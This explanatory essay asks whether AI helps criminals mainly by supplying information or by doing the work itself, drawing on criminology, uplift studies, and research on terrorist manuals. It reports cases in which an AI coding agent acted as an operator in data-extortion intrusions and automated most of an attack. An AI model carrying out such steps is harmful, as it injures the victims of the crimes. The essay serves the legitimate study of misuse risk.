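# Does AI help criminals by giving them information or by doing the work for them?

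## What is the difference between giving an offender information and doing the work?

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) as everyone else does, by asking it questions and by giving it work to do. AI companies and concerned governments try to estimate how much each use adds to crime. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, covers eight months of misuse in seven areas of harm, including hacking, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. How much AI adds in any of these areas depends on what was stopping people beforehand. Someone who lacked only an explanation can now get one from AI, but someone who already had the explanation and still could not commit the crime needs help carrying it out.

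Suppose an offender wants to break into a company's network, steal its files and demand money for them. A chatbot is an AI model that answers people in conversation but does not act. If the offender asks one for help, it explains how such intrusions usually proceed, and the offender still has to do the rest. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. If the offender gives an agent the same goal, the agent itself works on the network and reports back.

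An offender can use AI both to get information and to do the work. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to extort money over stolen data, potentially hitting at least 17 organisations within a month. The company said the AI had served as "both a technical consultant and active operator". To find out which role did the damage, one has to separate the two.

Uplift means how much more an offender achieves with AI than with the best help available without it. The comparison is essential. If a search engine turns up the same explanation in two minutes, the chatbot has provided very little uplift, however alarming the conversation looks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accordingly define an uplift study as one that compares people who have AI with a relevant baseline, such as people who have the internet but no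 AI. (Usage is not settled: *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for such studies, finds leading AI organisations using the word in contradictory senses.)

An offender gets information uplift when an AI tells or teaches them something but they still do the work, and execution uplift when the AI carries out steps of the crime.

Giving an offender information differs from doing the work largely because people often cannot do what they have read about. They lack tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 scheme for classifying potential attackers, borrows three kinds of it from the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. Somatic knowledge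 is physical, like the feel for a delicate manual task. Communal knowledge belongs to a group, and newcomers absorb it by working among its members. A chatbot might supply much of the weak kind, but it is harder to see how conversation alone could supply the other two.

In biology, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in the lab. Researchers disagree about how wide the gap between the two is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) traces the distinction between access to information and operational skill back to the beginnings of its field, but also cites an analysis according to which the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated.

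### The cases in between

Much of the help AI gives offenders falls between only giving information and carrying out the whole crime. One way to place it in that range is to ask what the person still has to do once the AI has finished.

When an AI coaches an offender, it is still giving information, because the offender does the work. The offender tries something, fails, describes the failure and gets a diagnosis. A manual cannot respond to a reader's particular mistake in this way. But the AI knows only what the offender reports, and beginners are often bad at noticing what went wrong.

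AI can also produce a ready-made artefact, such as a deceptive message or a working program. It has then carried out a step, and the offender only has to use the product. Even a chatbot can do this in fraud and hacking, because messages and programs are text, so a sufficiently complete answer may already be what the offender needed. A physical crime may require an object, which a chatbot can only describe. The same chatbot may therefore carry out a step for a fraudster but only advise someone in a laboratory, so the line between chatbot and agent is not the line between information and execution. Artefacts can be passed on too, and Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets sell pre-packaged AI tools that reduce the skill buyers need.

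AI can also help offenders by repeating, at scale, work they could do themselves. A competent fraudster gains no new ability when an AI writes a single message, but can reach far more people when it writes ten thousand, each fitted to its recipient. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish "efficacy uplift", when an attack becomes more likely to succeed, from "volume uplift", when offenders launch more attacks. They add "target uplift" for cases where AI lets offenders go after larger or better-defended victims.

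Automating most of the work in a crime doesn't necessarily remove most of the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Those decisions may be where an amateur would have failed.

Criminologists have drawn a related distinction for a different purpose. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes an existing division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, the last covering cases in which AI acts as an intermediary. An agent that performs an intrusion falls somewhere between "with" and "by". Its classification matters a great deal for deciding who is guilty, but less for measuring uplift, which depends on which steps the offender could not have managed alone.

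### Crimes as sequences of steps

Criminologists use the term "crime script" for the sequence of steps a type of crime requires, from preparation to keeping the proceeds. Derek Cornish introduced the idea in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He took it from cognitive science, where researchers had proposed that people store routines in memory rather like short plays. The standard example is a restaurant visit: enter, wait for a seat, order, eat, pay, leave. Cornish proposed that crimes have routines too, and that outsiders underestimate how much they involve because practised offenders carry them out so quickly.

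*Understanding eWhoring* (2019), which applies his general template to an online crime, lists the template's nine scenes in order: preparation, entry, pre-condition, instrumental pre-condition, instrumental initiation, instrumental actualisation, doing, post-condition and exit. Analysts can use the template to find parts of a crime they might otherwise overlook. For instance, after professional thieves steal a car, they must still conceal it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over.

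Cornish also used scripts to list the ways crimes go wrong and to match preventive measures to each point of failure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces a version for car theft, in which an immobiliser is meant to prevent the thief from completing the theft, an exit barrier from leaving the car park, and a tracking device from carrying out whatever comes next. Any one of these can stop a thief who handles every other step perfectly.

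Cornish's account also includes a version of the tacit knowledge problem. Drawing on a psychological theory of skill, he separates "knowing that" from "knowing how" and says practice turns the first into the second. Beginners have rough scripts, while experienced offenders have fallback options for foreseeable problems. They need these because crimes, unlike meals, take place in surroundings that hinder them.

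Researchers who study AI misuse now use lists like this. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides fraud into planning, gathering intelligence, falsification, engaging the victim, evasion and scaling up, and builds test questions for each stage. The usual list in cybersecurity is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue with 14 broad tactics. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) uses it to classify the activity of 832 banned accounts.

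### A simple model

Assigning a probability to each step turns a script into a rough calculation. If a crime succeeds only when every step does, its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Total harm is the number of people who try, multiplied by that chance and by the harm per success. Murray and colleagues use essentially this structure for nine kinds of cyberattack, adding a factor for the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year.

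The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Step | Chance of getting past it (invented) | Most that help at this step alone can multiply success |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the method | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Getting the means | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| Carrying it out | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Avoiding detection | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Keeping the proceeds | 0.4 | 2.5 times |

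Multiplying the chances together gives 0.004, or four successes in a thousand attempts. If every offender had perfect information, the chance of knowing the method would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of success would double to 0.008. If an agent instead raised the chance of carrying the crime out from 0.1 to 0.8, while half of the offenders still started with a mistaken idea of the method, the chance of success would rise eightfold, to 0.032. Both kinds of help together would raise it sixteenfold, to 0.064.

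As the right-hand column of the table shows, help at a step can multiply the chance of success by at most one divided by the current chance of passing that step, because no probability can exceed 1. If nine in ten people already pass a step, help there can increase overall success by at most about 11%. Large gains are possible only at the limiting step, where most attempts fail.

The agent wins here because the invented numbers make execution the hard step, and different numbers could reverse the result. If one person in ten knew the method and half of those who knew it could carry it out, perfect information would multiply the chance of success by ten, while the agent could at most double it. Information can also make execution easier. With the original numbers, if coaching also raised the chance of carrying the crime out from 0.1 to 0.3, information alone would raise the chance of success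 to 0.024, six times the starting point and not so far behind the agent. How far coaching can improve execution depends on how much tacit knowledge the crime requires, which only evidence about particular crimes can show.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation leaves out retries, among other things. If each attempt at a step has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of getting past it in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten attempts at the execution step raise 0.1 to about 0.65 without any AI, and overall success to about 0.026, most of the way to what the agent achieved. Persistence can therefore substitute for skill when failure has few consequences, but not when a failed attempt uses up scarce materials or alerts the police. An agent that makes retries take almost no effort changes the calculation again, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed than a person's.

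Steps also depend on one another. Suppose, as before, that half of all would-be offenders know the method and a tenth could carry it out, but that everyone in that tenth already knows it. Teaching the method to the other half then achieves nothing, because none of them could carry it out. Murray and colleagues deal with dependence by asking experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. They acknowledge that this still treats every step as either a success or a failure, although a partly failed step may let an attack continue and spoil it later. Their models also give little attention to defenders, who may adapt.

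These simplifications can change an estimate a lot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the chance of completing one type of cyberattack in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities of the phases gives 0.084, while an estimate based on evidence about the whole chain gives 0.60, roughly seven times as much. The paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question. Similar gaps are likely whenever guesses are multiplied together, because modest errors at each step compound.

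Finally, some people try only because the help exists. If an agent raises the chance of success to 0.032 and also draws in four newcomers for every existing offender, attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000 and successes from four to 160 (fewer if the newcomers are less skilled). Ratios are a poor measure for this group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as performance with AI divided by performance alone, which becomes infinite for someone who could do nothing unaided. That person may still have only a minute chance of success, so the absolute figures have to appear beside the ratio. Study designs built on the step model have the same problem.

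### Motive, opportunity, money and trust

Perhaps neither giving offenders information nor doing the work for them affects crime much, because other factors limit it. Cornish lists several things that must be in place before a crime can proceed, including motives, suitable targets and settings, co-offenders and equipment. An AI model does not obviously supply any of these.

Motive affects how many people try to commit a crime. If only ten people in the world want to commit some crime, raising each one's chance of success from 0.004 to 0.064 raises the expected number of successes from 0.04 to 0.64. That increase would go unnoticed if the crime were burglary but would be very serious if it involved a weapon capable of mass killing, so a lack of motive is less reassuring for crimes that could kill many people.

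Money and trust work differently because they can cap the number of crimes that pay. Of the thousand attempts in the table, ten reach the last step and four offenders keep the proceeds. With the agent, 80 reach the last step and the model predicts that 32 offenders will keep the proceeds. But if keeping the proceeds requires accomplices whom offenders can trust with the money, and there are only enough of them to handle five cases, the agent raises the number of paying crimes only from four to five. The other 75 victims still suffer an intrusion, so the harm grows much faster than the profit, though offenders who aren't getting paid may eventually stop.

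## How do people learn to commit crimes, and does training make them better at it?

Before AI, would-be offenders who lacked skills or accomplices looked for them among people already committing crimes. In his general theory of differential association, the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland argued that people learn criminal behaviour from those close to them, and that someone who hears more reasons for breaking the law than for obeying it will tend to break it. He divided what people learn into techniques, "which are sometimes very simple", and the motives, attitudes and excuses that go with them (1947, quoted in Loughran, Nguyen and colleagues, *The Returns to Criminal Capital*, 2013).

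Sutherland had earlier written *The Professional Thief* (1937) from interviews with one such thief. He says, in a passage that Shover (1972) reproduces in *Structures and Careers in Burglary*, that tutelage was likely to begin with a crisis. A man lost his job, or the police caught him at some amateur theft, and he asked thieves he knew for a small part in one of their thefts. They explained the plan and his role in it. Over the following months he also picked up what Sutherland called "larceny sense", which meant knowing how to dispose of stolen goods, deal with lawyers and policemen, and behave among thieves. Hardly anyone taught him this explicitly, which makes it a good example of communal tacit knowledge.

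In *Getting into Street Crime*, McCarthy and Hagan (1995) coined the term "criminal capital", modeled on "human capital", which economists use for the skills that raise a worker's earnings. Criminal capital covers the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more successful at crime, though some criminologists count the contacts separately, as social capital. Among 390 homeless young people in Canada, those with more ties to offenders had more contact with criminal tutors, and those with more contact with tutors did more stealing, drug selling and prostitution. The pattern held when the study controlled for home and school experiences, hardship on the street and earlier offending.

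But McCarthy and Hagan measured how much crime these young people committed, not how well they committed it. A teenager may steal more often because a tutor has taught him to steal well, or because the tutor has persuaded him that stealing isn't wrong. Their result supports Sutherland, though it doesn't show whether learning the skills or learning the attitudes led to more crime.

### What a tutor passes on

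Technique is the easiest part of a criminal's education to recognise. Letkemann (1971) interviewed 45 experienced property offenders for the doctoral thesis behind the book *Crime as Work*. Some had learned mechanical skills through fairly formal instruction in prison. One safecracker had spent thirteen months as a teenager trying to get moved into the workshop where the prison kept its toughest convicts, because about fifteen of them were good safecrackers. The safecrackers watched him for six months before they taught him anything. He then learned the trade "from A to Z", entirely in theory, mostly during exercise periods.

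Prison talk alone was sometimes enough to teach safecracking. Letkemann's respondents told him of several ex-prisoners who had learned only this way and whose first jobs succeeded completely, though nobody counted the failures. But a bank robber told him that prison was a worse place to learn robbery, because robbery depends more on practice. Unlike a safecracker, who has to master an object, a robber has to manage frightened people, which is hard to rehearse in conversation.

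Letkemann found little sign of a traditional apprenticeship. Most offenders worked with equals, and much of what they knew was common sense that they had learned to apply systematically. Part of this is recognising that a crime is possible. As Hagan and McCarthy (1997) point out in *Criminal Embeddedness and Criminal Capital*, an empty house is a criminal opportunity only to someone who sees it that way. One of Letkemann's burglars heard other inmates discuss a type of burglary that he expected to pay better, and switched to it. He said that it took no real skill and that he had simply never thought of it. The same man once spent six hours trying to open an unfamiliar safe, failed, and only afterwards worked out what equipment he had needed. He deliberately avoided asking other prisoners about crime, but one question to the right person might have told him what to bring.

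Burglars relied on contacts. Shover read 34 biographies and autobiographies of thieves, interviewed 47 imprisoned burglars and nine men outside prison, and gave a questionnaire to another 88 prisoners. He was mainly interested in "good burglars", whom other thieves respected for their competence and discretion, and found only ten among the men he interviewed. A good burglar needed a partner, a source of information about where valuables were, a buyer for what he stole and, sooner or later, a capable lawyer. Of the 88 men given the questionnaire, 53 had received a tip about a place to burgle. Fences, who bought stolen goods, also taught beginners which goods were worth taking, lent them money and introduced them to established crews.

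A fence could also give a beginner confidence. Shover suggests that just completing a first sale made crime look less risky, apart from anything the fence had explained. Other people often gave beginners a reason to take part, too. Letkemann's safecracker started breaking into buildings as a schoolboy because other boys were already doing it and mocked those who weren't.

### Do offenders with mentors do better?

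*Mentors and Criminal Achievement* (Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy, 2006) reports the best-known numbers, which come from interviews with 268 men in five federal prisons in Quebec. The interviews lasted about two hours and covered the three years before each man's imprisonment. Of these men, 39% said a mentor had introduced them to crime. The mentors were on average 11.4 years older than their protégés, who tended to meet them in late adolescence or early adulthood, when most young offenders are giving up crime.

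Morselli and colleagues measured criminal success by illegal earnings and experience of incarceration. Having a mentor was directly linked to less incarceration, but it was linked to higher earnings only indirectly, through other factors in their statistical model. A mentor's most immediate benefit may therefore have been helping a man stay out of prison, which is a different step of the crime script from carrying out the theft. Of these men, 61% had got into crime without a mentor.

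*The intangible benefits of criminal mentorship* (Ouellet, Bouchard and Thomas, 2022) examined the life stories of 28 offenders. Half said they had had a mentor, although many of these relationships did not meet the study's definition of criminal mentorship, which required direct support in committing crimes. Some of the benefits of mentorship were information, such as career advice and practical skills. Others were a criminal partnership, a better reputation, protection, and enough independence for the protégé to succeed alone. The study shows what kinds of help mentors can provide, but 28 stories are too few to show reliably how common each kind is.

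Accomplices are easier to study than mentors because far more offenders have them. *Pathways to Desistance*, an American study, followed 1,354 teenagers whom courts in Phoenix and Philadelphia had found guilty of serious offences. *Capitalizing on Criminal Accomplices* (2018) uses its data to compare young people who offended with others and those who did not. Those with past or present accomplices were more likely to have some illegal income, even after allowing for how often they offended. Accomplices therefore seem to help teenagers make money from criminal opportunities, though there was minimal evidence that those with accomplices earned larger amounts.

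Loughran and colleagues used the same teenagers to study whether people earn more from crime as they gain experience. Over three years, 496 of them reported illegal earnings at some point. Comparing the weekly earnings of those who had committed many crimes with the earnings of those who had committed few would leave out everyone who had no illegal earnings, including people who may have avoided crime because they expected to be bad at it. Loughran and colleagues therefore also modelled who took part in crime, and used that model to correct the comparison.

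| Compared with otherwise similar offenders | Extra weekly illegal earnings, uncorrected | After correcting for who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 21–110 past crimes rather than 0–2 | 110% | About 14%, not statistically significant |
| Specialising in one or two types of crime | 61% | 27–32% |
| One point more on a scale of friends' offending | 15% | About 8%, borderline |

After the correction, experience made no detectable difference to earnings until a teenager had committed more than 110 money-making crimes. Beyond that point, teenagers earned roughly twice as much as beginners, and further crimes added little. If this is right, offenders do get better with practice, but only after a great deal of it. Even the doubling may be an overestimate, because the correction accounts for who takes part in crime but not for the possibility that people who happen to earn well go on to commit more crimes.

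### Do mentors make good criminals or choose them?

The mentor studies have a worse version of this problem. Letkemann asked his respondents whom they would teach. They said a pupil had to be "solid", meaning he would take punishment rather than inform on anyone. He also needed common sense and persistence, and one safecracker would not teach anyone who lacked mechanical ability. Another man said a safecracker would want a pupil who might later make a useful partner.

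*Délinquance, performance et capital social* (Morselli and Tremblay, 2004) summarises McCarthy and Hagan's later work on which street youths in Toronto made the most money from crime. The highest earners wanted to be rich, concentrated on particular crimes, worked readily with others, and were confident, quick-witted and reliable. People with these qualities might well have done better without any teaching, and a sensible mentor would have picked the same people. So when men with mentors turn out to be more successful, some of the difference is probably due to qualities they already had.

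Prison samples add a further difficulty. Morselli and Tremblay describe how the Quebec interviewers chose most of their subjects at random from prison lists, which left out offenders who had avoided prison. If mentors help people avoid prison, their most successful pupils are missing and the study understates mentors' effect. If mentors lead people into more serious crimes with longer sentences, the sample may contain too many of their pupils. It's hard to say which error is larger.

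A better test would assign offenders to experienced companions more or less at random, and juvenile custody comes fairly close to this. *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2007) studied 8,216 young people who left 169 correctional facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. Courts and officials do not assign teenagers to facilities at random, so comparing one facility with another would be misleading. But the population within each facility keeps changing as sentences begin and end, so two teenagers with similar records may serve time there with quite different people because one arrived a few months later. The study relied only on this variation, and checked that it had almost no connection with the teenagers' backgrounds.

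They found that the effect of peers depended on whether a teenager already had a record of the same crime. Among teenagers with a record of burglary, when the share of peers with such a record rose by 16 percentage points (one standard deviation), the chance of a new burglary charge within a year of release rose from 13.6% to 16.6%. For serious drug crimes, a ten-point rise in the share raised the chance from 28.5% to 31.6%. Petty theft, minor drug offences, aggravated assault and serious sex offences showed similar effects. Teenagers with no record of a given crime showed no such effect. Across all ten types of crime they examined, the average effect on these teenagers was about a twentieth of the effect on those with a record.

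This is the strongest causal evidence in the field, and it doesn't fit the popular idea that custody turns petty offenders into all-round criminals. Bayer and colleagues suggest that knowledge about a crime is most useful to people who already commit it. Another explanation they offer is that friends may encourage drug use or form networks. The effects appeared larger in facilities that teenagers attended by day while living at home, which would make sense if they were meeting future accomplices from nearby neighbourhoods.

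New charges are also an awkward measure of skill, because they are filed only when the police have caught someone, or think they have. A teenager who had learned to avoid arrest would look the same as one who had given up crime.

### The case that most crime takes no skill

Several prominent criminologists think this line of research exaggerates how much there is to learn. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argue that most crimes are simple acts that bring quick rewards, and that the people who commit them lack self-control. Hirschi had earlier described the criminal career, in terms of skill and sophistication, as one "that starts with little of either and goes downhill from there". Marcus Felson reaches a similar view by looking at opportunities for crime. The approach he and Lawrence Cohen proposed in 1979 doesn't include training among the conditions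 for a crime, which happens when someone willing to commit it meets a suitable target and nobody is around to prevent it.

This view has a good deal of support. Letkemann's respondents laughed about the burglaries of their youth, which had taken much more daring than ability. The least experienced earners in Loughran and colleagues' data reported making an average of $441 a week from crime, while the average legal wage in the whole sample was $290, though a few large earners pull such averages up. Shover thought that burglars depended on being taught, but he accepted earlier findings that cheque forgers and armed robbers largely managed without teaching.

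Low self-control may even help some offenders earn more. In *Criminal Achievement, Offender Networks and the Benefits of Low Self-Control*, Morselli and Tremblay (2004) analysed 156 of the Quebec prisoners and separated those who preyed on victims from those who traded in illegal markets. Among the predatory offenders, men with less self-control earned more. Among the traders, men earned more if their contacts did not all know one another, presumably because they could act as go-betweens. The first result supports Gottfredson and Hirschi's emphasis on self-control but conflicts with their view of impulsive offenders as failures. It also suggests that nerve can increase an offender's earnings without any training.

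Both camps can be right if they have different crimes in mind. Most offences are probably as easy as Felson, Gottfredson and Hirschi believe. Nearly everyone already knows how to commit an easy crime, so an explanation from an AI would add almost nothing. Safecracking in the 1960s was hard, and so is selling a lorryload of stolen furs. Skilled crimes like these may be a small share of all offences, but they are the ones where better information or equipment could help an offender.

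### How much of a mentor could an AI replace?

An AI adviser could take over much of the teaching. Anything a safecracker can pass on in a prison exercise yard can be put into words, and a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions. It could give beginners some of the advice that fences gave about which goods were valuable, and mention possibilities they had never considered, as prison gossip did for Letkemann's burglar.

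AI would have a larger effect on who gets taught. Skilled offenders guarded their methods. "It's the only thing he really has," one of Letkemann's respondents said of the specialist's knowledge. The sociologist Richard Cloward argued in 1959 that people have unequal access to illegitimate careers, just as they do to legitimate ones, and the safecrackers' six months of scrutiny was one barrier to access. People don't need a reputation to use a chatbot, although AI companies do try to make their models refuse criminal requests.

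But the people whom mentors turned away were often impulsive, indiscreet or bad with their hands, and explaining a technique to them would not change that. The success of mentored offenders therefore probably overstates how much the same information would help an average chatbot user. The Florida results also give some reason to expect that advice will help active offenders more than newcomers. However, those results come from teenagers talking to one another in the 1990s, and the pattern might not hold for an AI tutor that is far more knowledgeable and always available.

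An agent could go further and do part of an accomplice's work, at least where that work happens on a computer. Shover thought that sophisticated burglary usually took two people because one person couldn't handle the alarms, safes and police alone. A complicated fraud or intrusion may also be too much work for one offender. If an agent affects earnings as accomplices did in the Pathways data, it will mostly increase the number of people who make some money from crime, and will do less to raise the earnings of those who already make a lot. The analogy is loose, though, because a teenager's accomplice may also bring friends, local knowledge and courage.

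Courage and a reason to take part are the hardest items to classify. A chatbot can produce encouragement and excuses, but we can't tell from these studies whether they would influence someone as much as the approval of an admired man eleven years older or the mockery of classmates.

An AI could not supply the reputation, protection and introductions that the people studied by Ouellet and colleagues and by Shover got from others. It can describe what a fence does, but it can't vouch for a newcomer to a fence who fears the police, because he wants to hear from someone he already trusts. A commercial AI service is also not "solid" in the prisoners' sense, because the company that runs it can examine what its customers have been doing, as Anthropic did with the accounts it banned.

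## Have crime and bomb-making manuals turned readers into capable attackers?

Anyone could buy a manual without first winning a safecracker's trust. Manuals explained what a tutor would but did none of the work, so they are the closest historical test of how much information alone helps criminals. Bomb-making manuals are the best documented because governments have worried about them for so long. Johann Most, a German anarchist who wrote one in the 1880s, warned readers of his newspaper that possessing arms was "only half the story", since one also had to know how to use them.

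The most famous of these manuals is *The Anarchist Cookbook* (1971). William Powell compiled it as an angry nineteen-year-old, largely from material he found in the New York Public Library. He later disowned it and asked for it to go out of print, but his publisher held the copyright. By the 1990s people were sharing similar texts online, and in 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress ordered a study of them. The resulting report, the US Department of Justice's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), concluded that instructions were easy to find in print and online and would continue to play a significant part in crime.

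The department also had to work out what the government could ban without violating the constitutional protection of free speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law that followed, in 1999, forbids people to teach or distribute such information only if they intend it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or know that the recipient intends this. Americans may therefore own a manual, and usually may publish one.

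British law goes much further. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and prosecutors do not have to prove any plan to use it. A 2006 act added an offence of disseminating terrorist publications, and a 2019 act extended the possession offence to viewing such material online. Juries sometimes accept the excuse. In 2017, a Birmingham jury acquitted a student who said he had printed part of *The Anarchist Cookbook* for a university role-playing game.

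### Techne and mētis

Whether these laws prevent many attacks depends on how much a reader can learn from a manual. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argues that it is less than most people assume. He distinguishes techne from mētis. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which is the same everywhere and which a writer can break down into "small, explicit, logical steps". Mētis is practical skill, much of it tacit, that varies from place to place. Militants can get techne from a manual, a website or a lecture at a training camp, but they have to practise to get mētis.

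Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) draws on five months of interviews in Britain and Spain with militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. It reports that the doctors behind the failed 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow were far better educated than the men who bombed London's transport system in 2005, but worse at making bombs. Al-Qaeda chose two veterans of the fighting in Bosnia as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they struggled to rent a flat in California, let alone learn English and qualify as pilots. Their replacements had lived in Germany for years. The 2004 Madrid train bombers got their explosives through drug dealers, one of whom knew a former miner.

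The London comparison is imperfect because two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so they may have had better instruction as well as more practical sense. Official British inquiries also disagreed about how much expertise their bombs had required. Kenney's mētis is also a very broad category, which includes a feel for handling dangerous materials, speaking the local language, finding somewhere to live and knowing someone who knows a miner. A chatbot can help with some of this, for example by translating a tenancy agreement, but it can't provide the connection to the miner.

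Kenney argues most convincingly that militants risk detection whether or not they practise. Neighbours, shopkeepers and police may notice those who build and test devices, while those who avoid practising make mistakes that give them away. Some trainers let students fire a weapon or set off a charge only on the last day, which keeps the camp secret but leaves the students with hardly any practice.

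### Was online training bad by nature or just badly run?

In *The Internet*, Anne Stenersen (2008) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that online manuals formed a library which sympathisers mostly maintained for themselves, rather than the "virtual training camp" run by al-Qaeda that some analysts feared. The best-known collection held around 300 Arabic documents, totalling some 10,000 pages, and its homepage had received more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Much of the material came from US Army manuals and the same sort of cookbooks that worried Congress.

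A beginner had no good way of telling which of the 10,000 pages to trust. Enthusiasts compiled manuals on subjects they did not understand, and other enthusiasts failed to spot the errors. The forums' resident experts seemed to have little or no practical experience. One member complained that a video others had praised taught unskilled viewers nothing. Another suspected that someone had altered a set of lessons to injure whoever followed them. Stenersen also cites Petter Nesser's research on jihadist cells in Europe, which found at most one that had developed its abilities entirely online. She suggests calling the internet a "pre-school of jihad", where recruits learned the basics before real training.

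Stenersen and Kenney agree that online material had produced few capable attackers, but they explain it differently. Kenney thinks al-Qaeda made little use of the internet for training partly because practical skills are hard to pass on that way. Stenersen thinks nobody had seriously tried to train people online. If Kenney is right, a better manual or a more patient teacher would change little, but if Stenersen is right, the weakness was in the teaching, and an AI that teaches well could fix it.

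Stenersen's later paper, *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (2013), describes an attempt at better teaching, a course that an anonymous instructor ran on a jihadist forum in April and May 2011. He posted ten lessons, set homework and answered questions. The thread had more than 19,000 views by November, but only 58 people posted in it during the month of the course, nine of them more than ten times. Six handed in answers to the exam at the end of the first part. Then the instructor vanished and the course stopped. Nobody outside the forum knows who the six were or whether they ever built anything, so the course is evidence of interest in interactive teaching but not that such teaching worked. Stenersen still thought that attacks by individuals would become a greater threat if jihadist groups copied commercial distance learning.

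### What convicted terrorists learned online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) draws on press reports and court documents about 223 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorism, or who had died carrying out an attack in Britain, from 1990 to 2014. Of these, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and the figure was 76% from 2012 onwards. About a third had prepared an attack with online resources, and one in ten had used them to get past a particular obstacle in their planning.

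People who plotted attacks were more likely to have learned online if they planned a harder kind of attack. The odds were 3.34 times as high for those planning to use a home-made bomb as for the others. Those who learned online also had 4.39 times the odds of having met other extremists in person, so online learning went together with face-to-face contact rather than replacing it. Plotters who had attended training camps were also more likely to have learned online, which fits Stenersen's description of the internet as a pre-school. The paper states in its summary that cell members relied more on online learning than lone attackers did, but reports the opposite in its results.

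These figures describe what people looked up and are weak evidence of what they could do afterwards. Gill and colleagues cite the London and Glasgow car bombers of 2007 as an example of people using the internet to get past obstacles. The bombers researched their method and bought some components online. Kenney uses the same men as his example of incompetence. They may have solved the problem they looked up and then failed at the next one.

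In their reply, *Same Kind of Different*, Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017) ask whether a crude search counts as learning. A plotter may go online only to check what someone has told him in person. If one member of a cell downloads a document and hands out copies, the others will look as though they never used the internet. One man in the sample had 17,779 files of ideological material, and he is very unlikely to have read them all.

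The 54% could be too low or too high. Gill and colleagues recorded "no" whenever their sources did not mention online learning, and the sources explicitly ruled it out less than 5% of the time, so they will have missed some learners. But possessing certain documents is a crime under British law, and half the convictions were for supporting activities rather than planned attacks, so some people may be in the sample because of what they downloaded.

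Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, reviewed 61 cases since 2001 in which Islamist extremists targeted, or appeared to target, the United States. They concluded that the internet had sometimes helped but had "scarcely ever been necessary". Several plotters looked up bombs online, but only the two brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 built ones that worked. The man who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 had weeks of hands-on training from instructors in Pakistan, and his bomb still failed. Shootings at two military sites accounted for 14 of the 19 deaths in these cases.

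This is good evidence that most would-be bombers in America were inept. It is weaker evidence about whether information helps. Many of the plotters contacted the FBI unknowingly while looking for accomplices online, so the police stopped them before anyone could see what they would have managed. And when Mueller and Stewart say that the internet was unnecessary, they mean that people could have got the same things from pamphlets, the telephone book or the evening news. The internet may therefore have added little even if printed manuals had already helped a lot.

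Ramsay (2016), in *‘Terrorist’ Use of the Internet*, complains that researchers have hardly ever compared the results of attacks carried out with and without the internet. His own rough comparisons favour the sceptics. Anarchists in the late nineteenth century carried out assassinations and massacres about as often, and about as lethally, as recent jihadists. But those anarchists had Most's manual, so the comparison doesn't show what attackers would do without instructions.

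### Attackers who taught themselves

A few people have done terrible damage with little more than written material. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, reportedly picked up ideas from far-right literature, then experimented on an abandoned farm. Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed the government quarter in Oslo in 2011, by his own account spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions online, then two months making the explosive. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon worked from an article in an al-Qaeda magazine, and their two bombs killed three people.

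These cases refute any claim that a bomber must have a teacher. They weaken Kenney's argument less, because McVeigh and Breivik put the reading aside and practised, as he says people have to, in places where nobody was watching. McVeigh had also been a soldier and had an accomplice. Stenersen concludes from Breivik's diary that success required high motivation, patience and intelligence, and that people with these qualities do not need jihadist manuals because they can piece together what they need from ordinary books and websites.

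Few would-be attackers are like that. José Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, was at the other extreme. In 2001 he proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found on the internet, and his superiors told him to plan something conventional. He had plenty of information but needed someone to tell him that the idea wasn't feasible.

### The readers nobody counts

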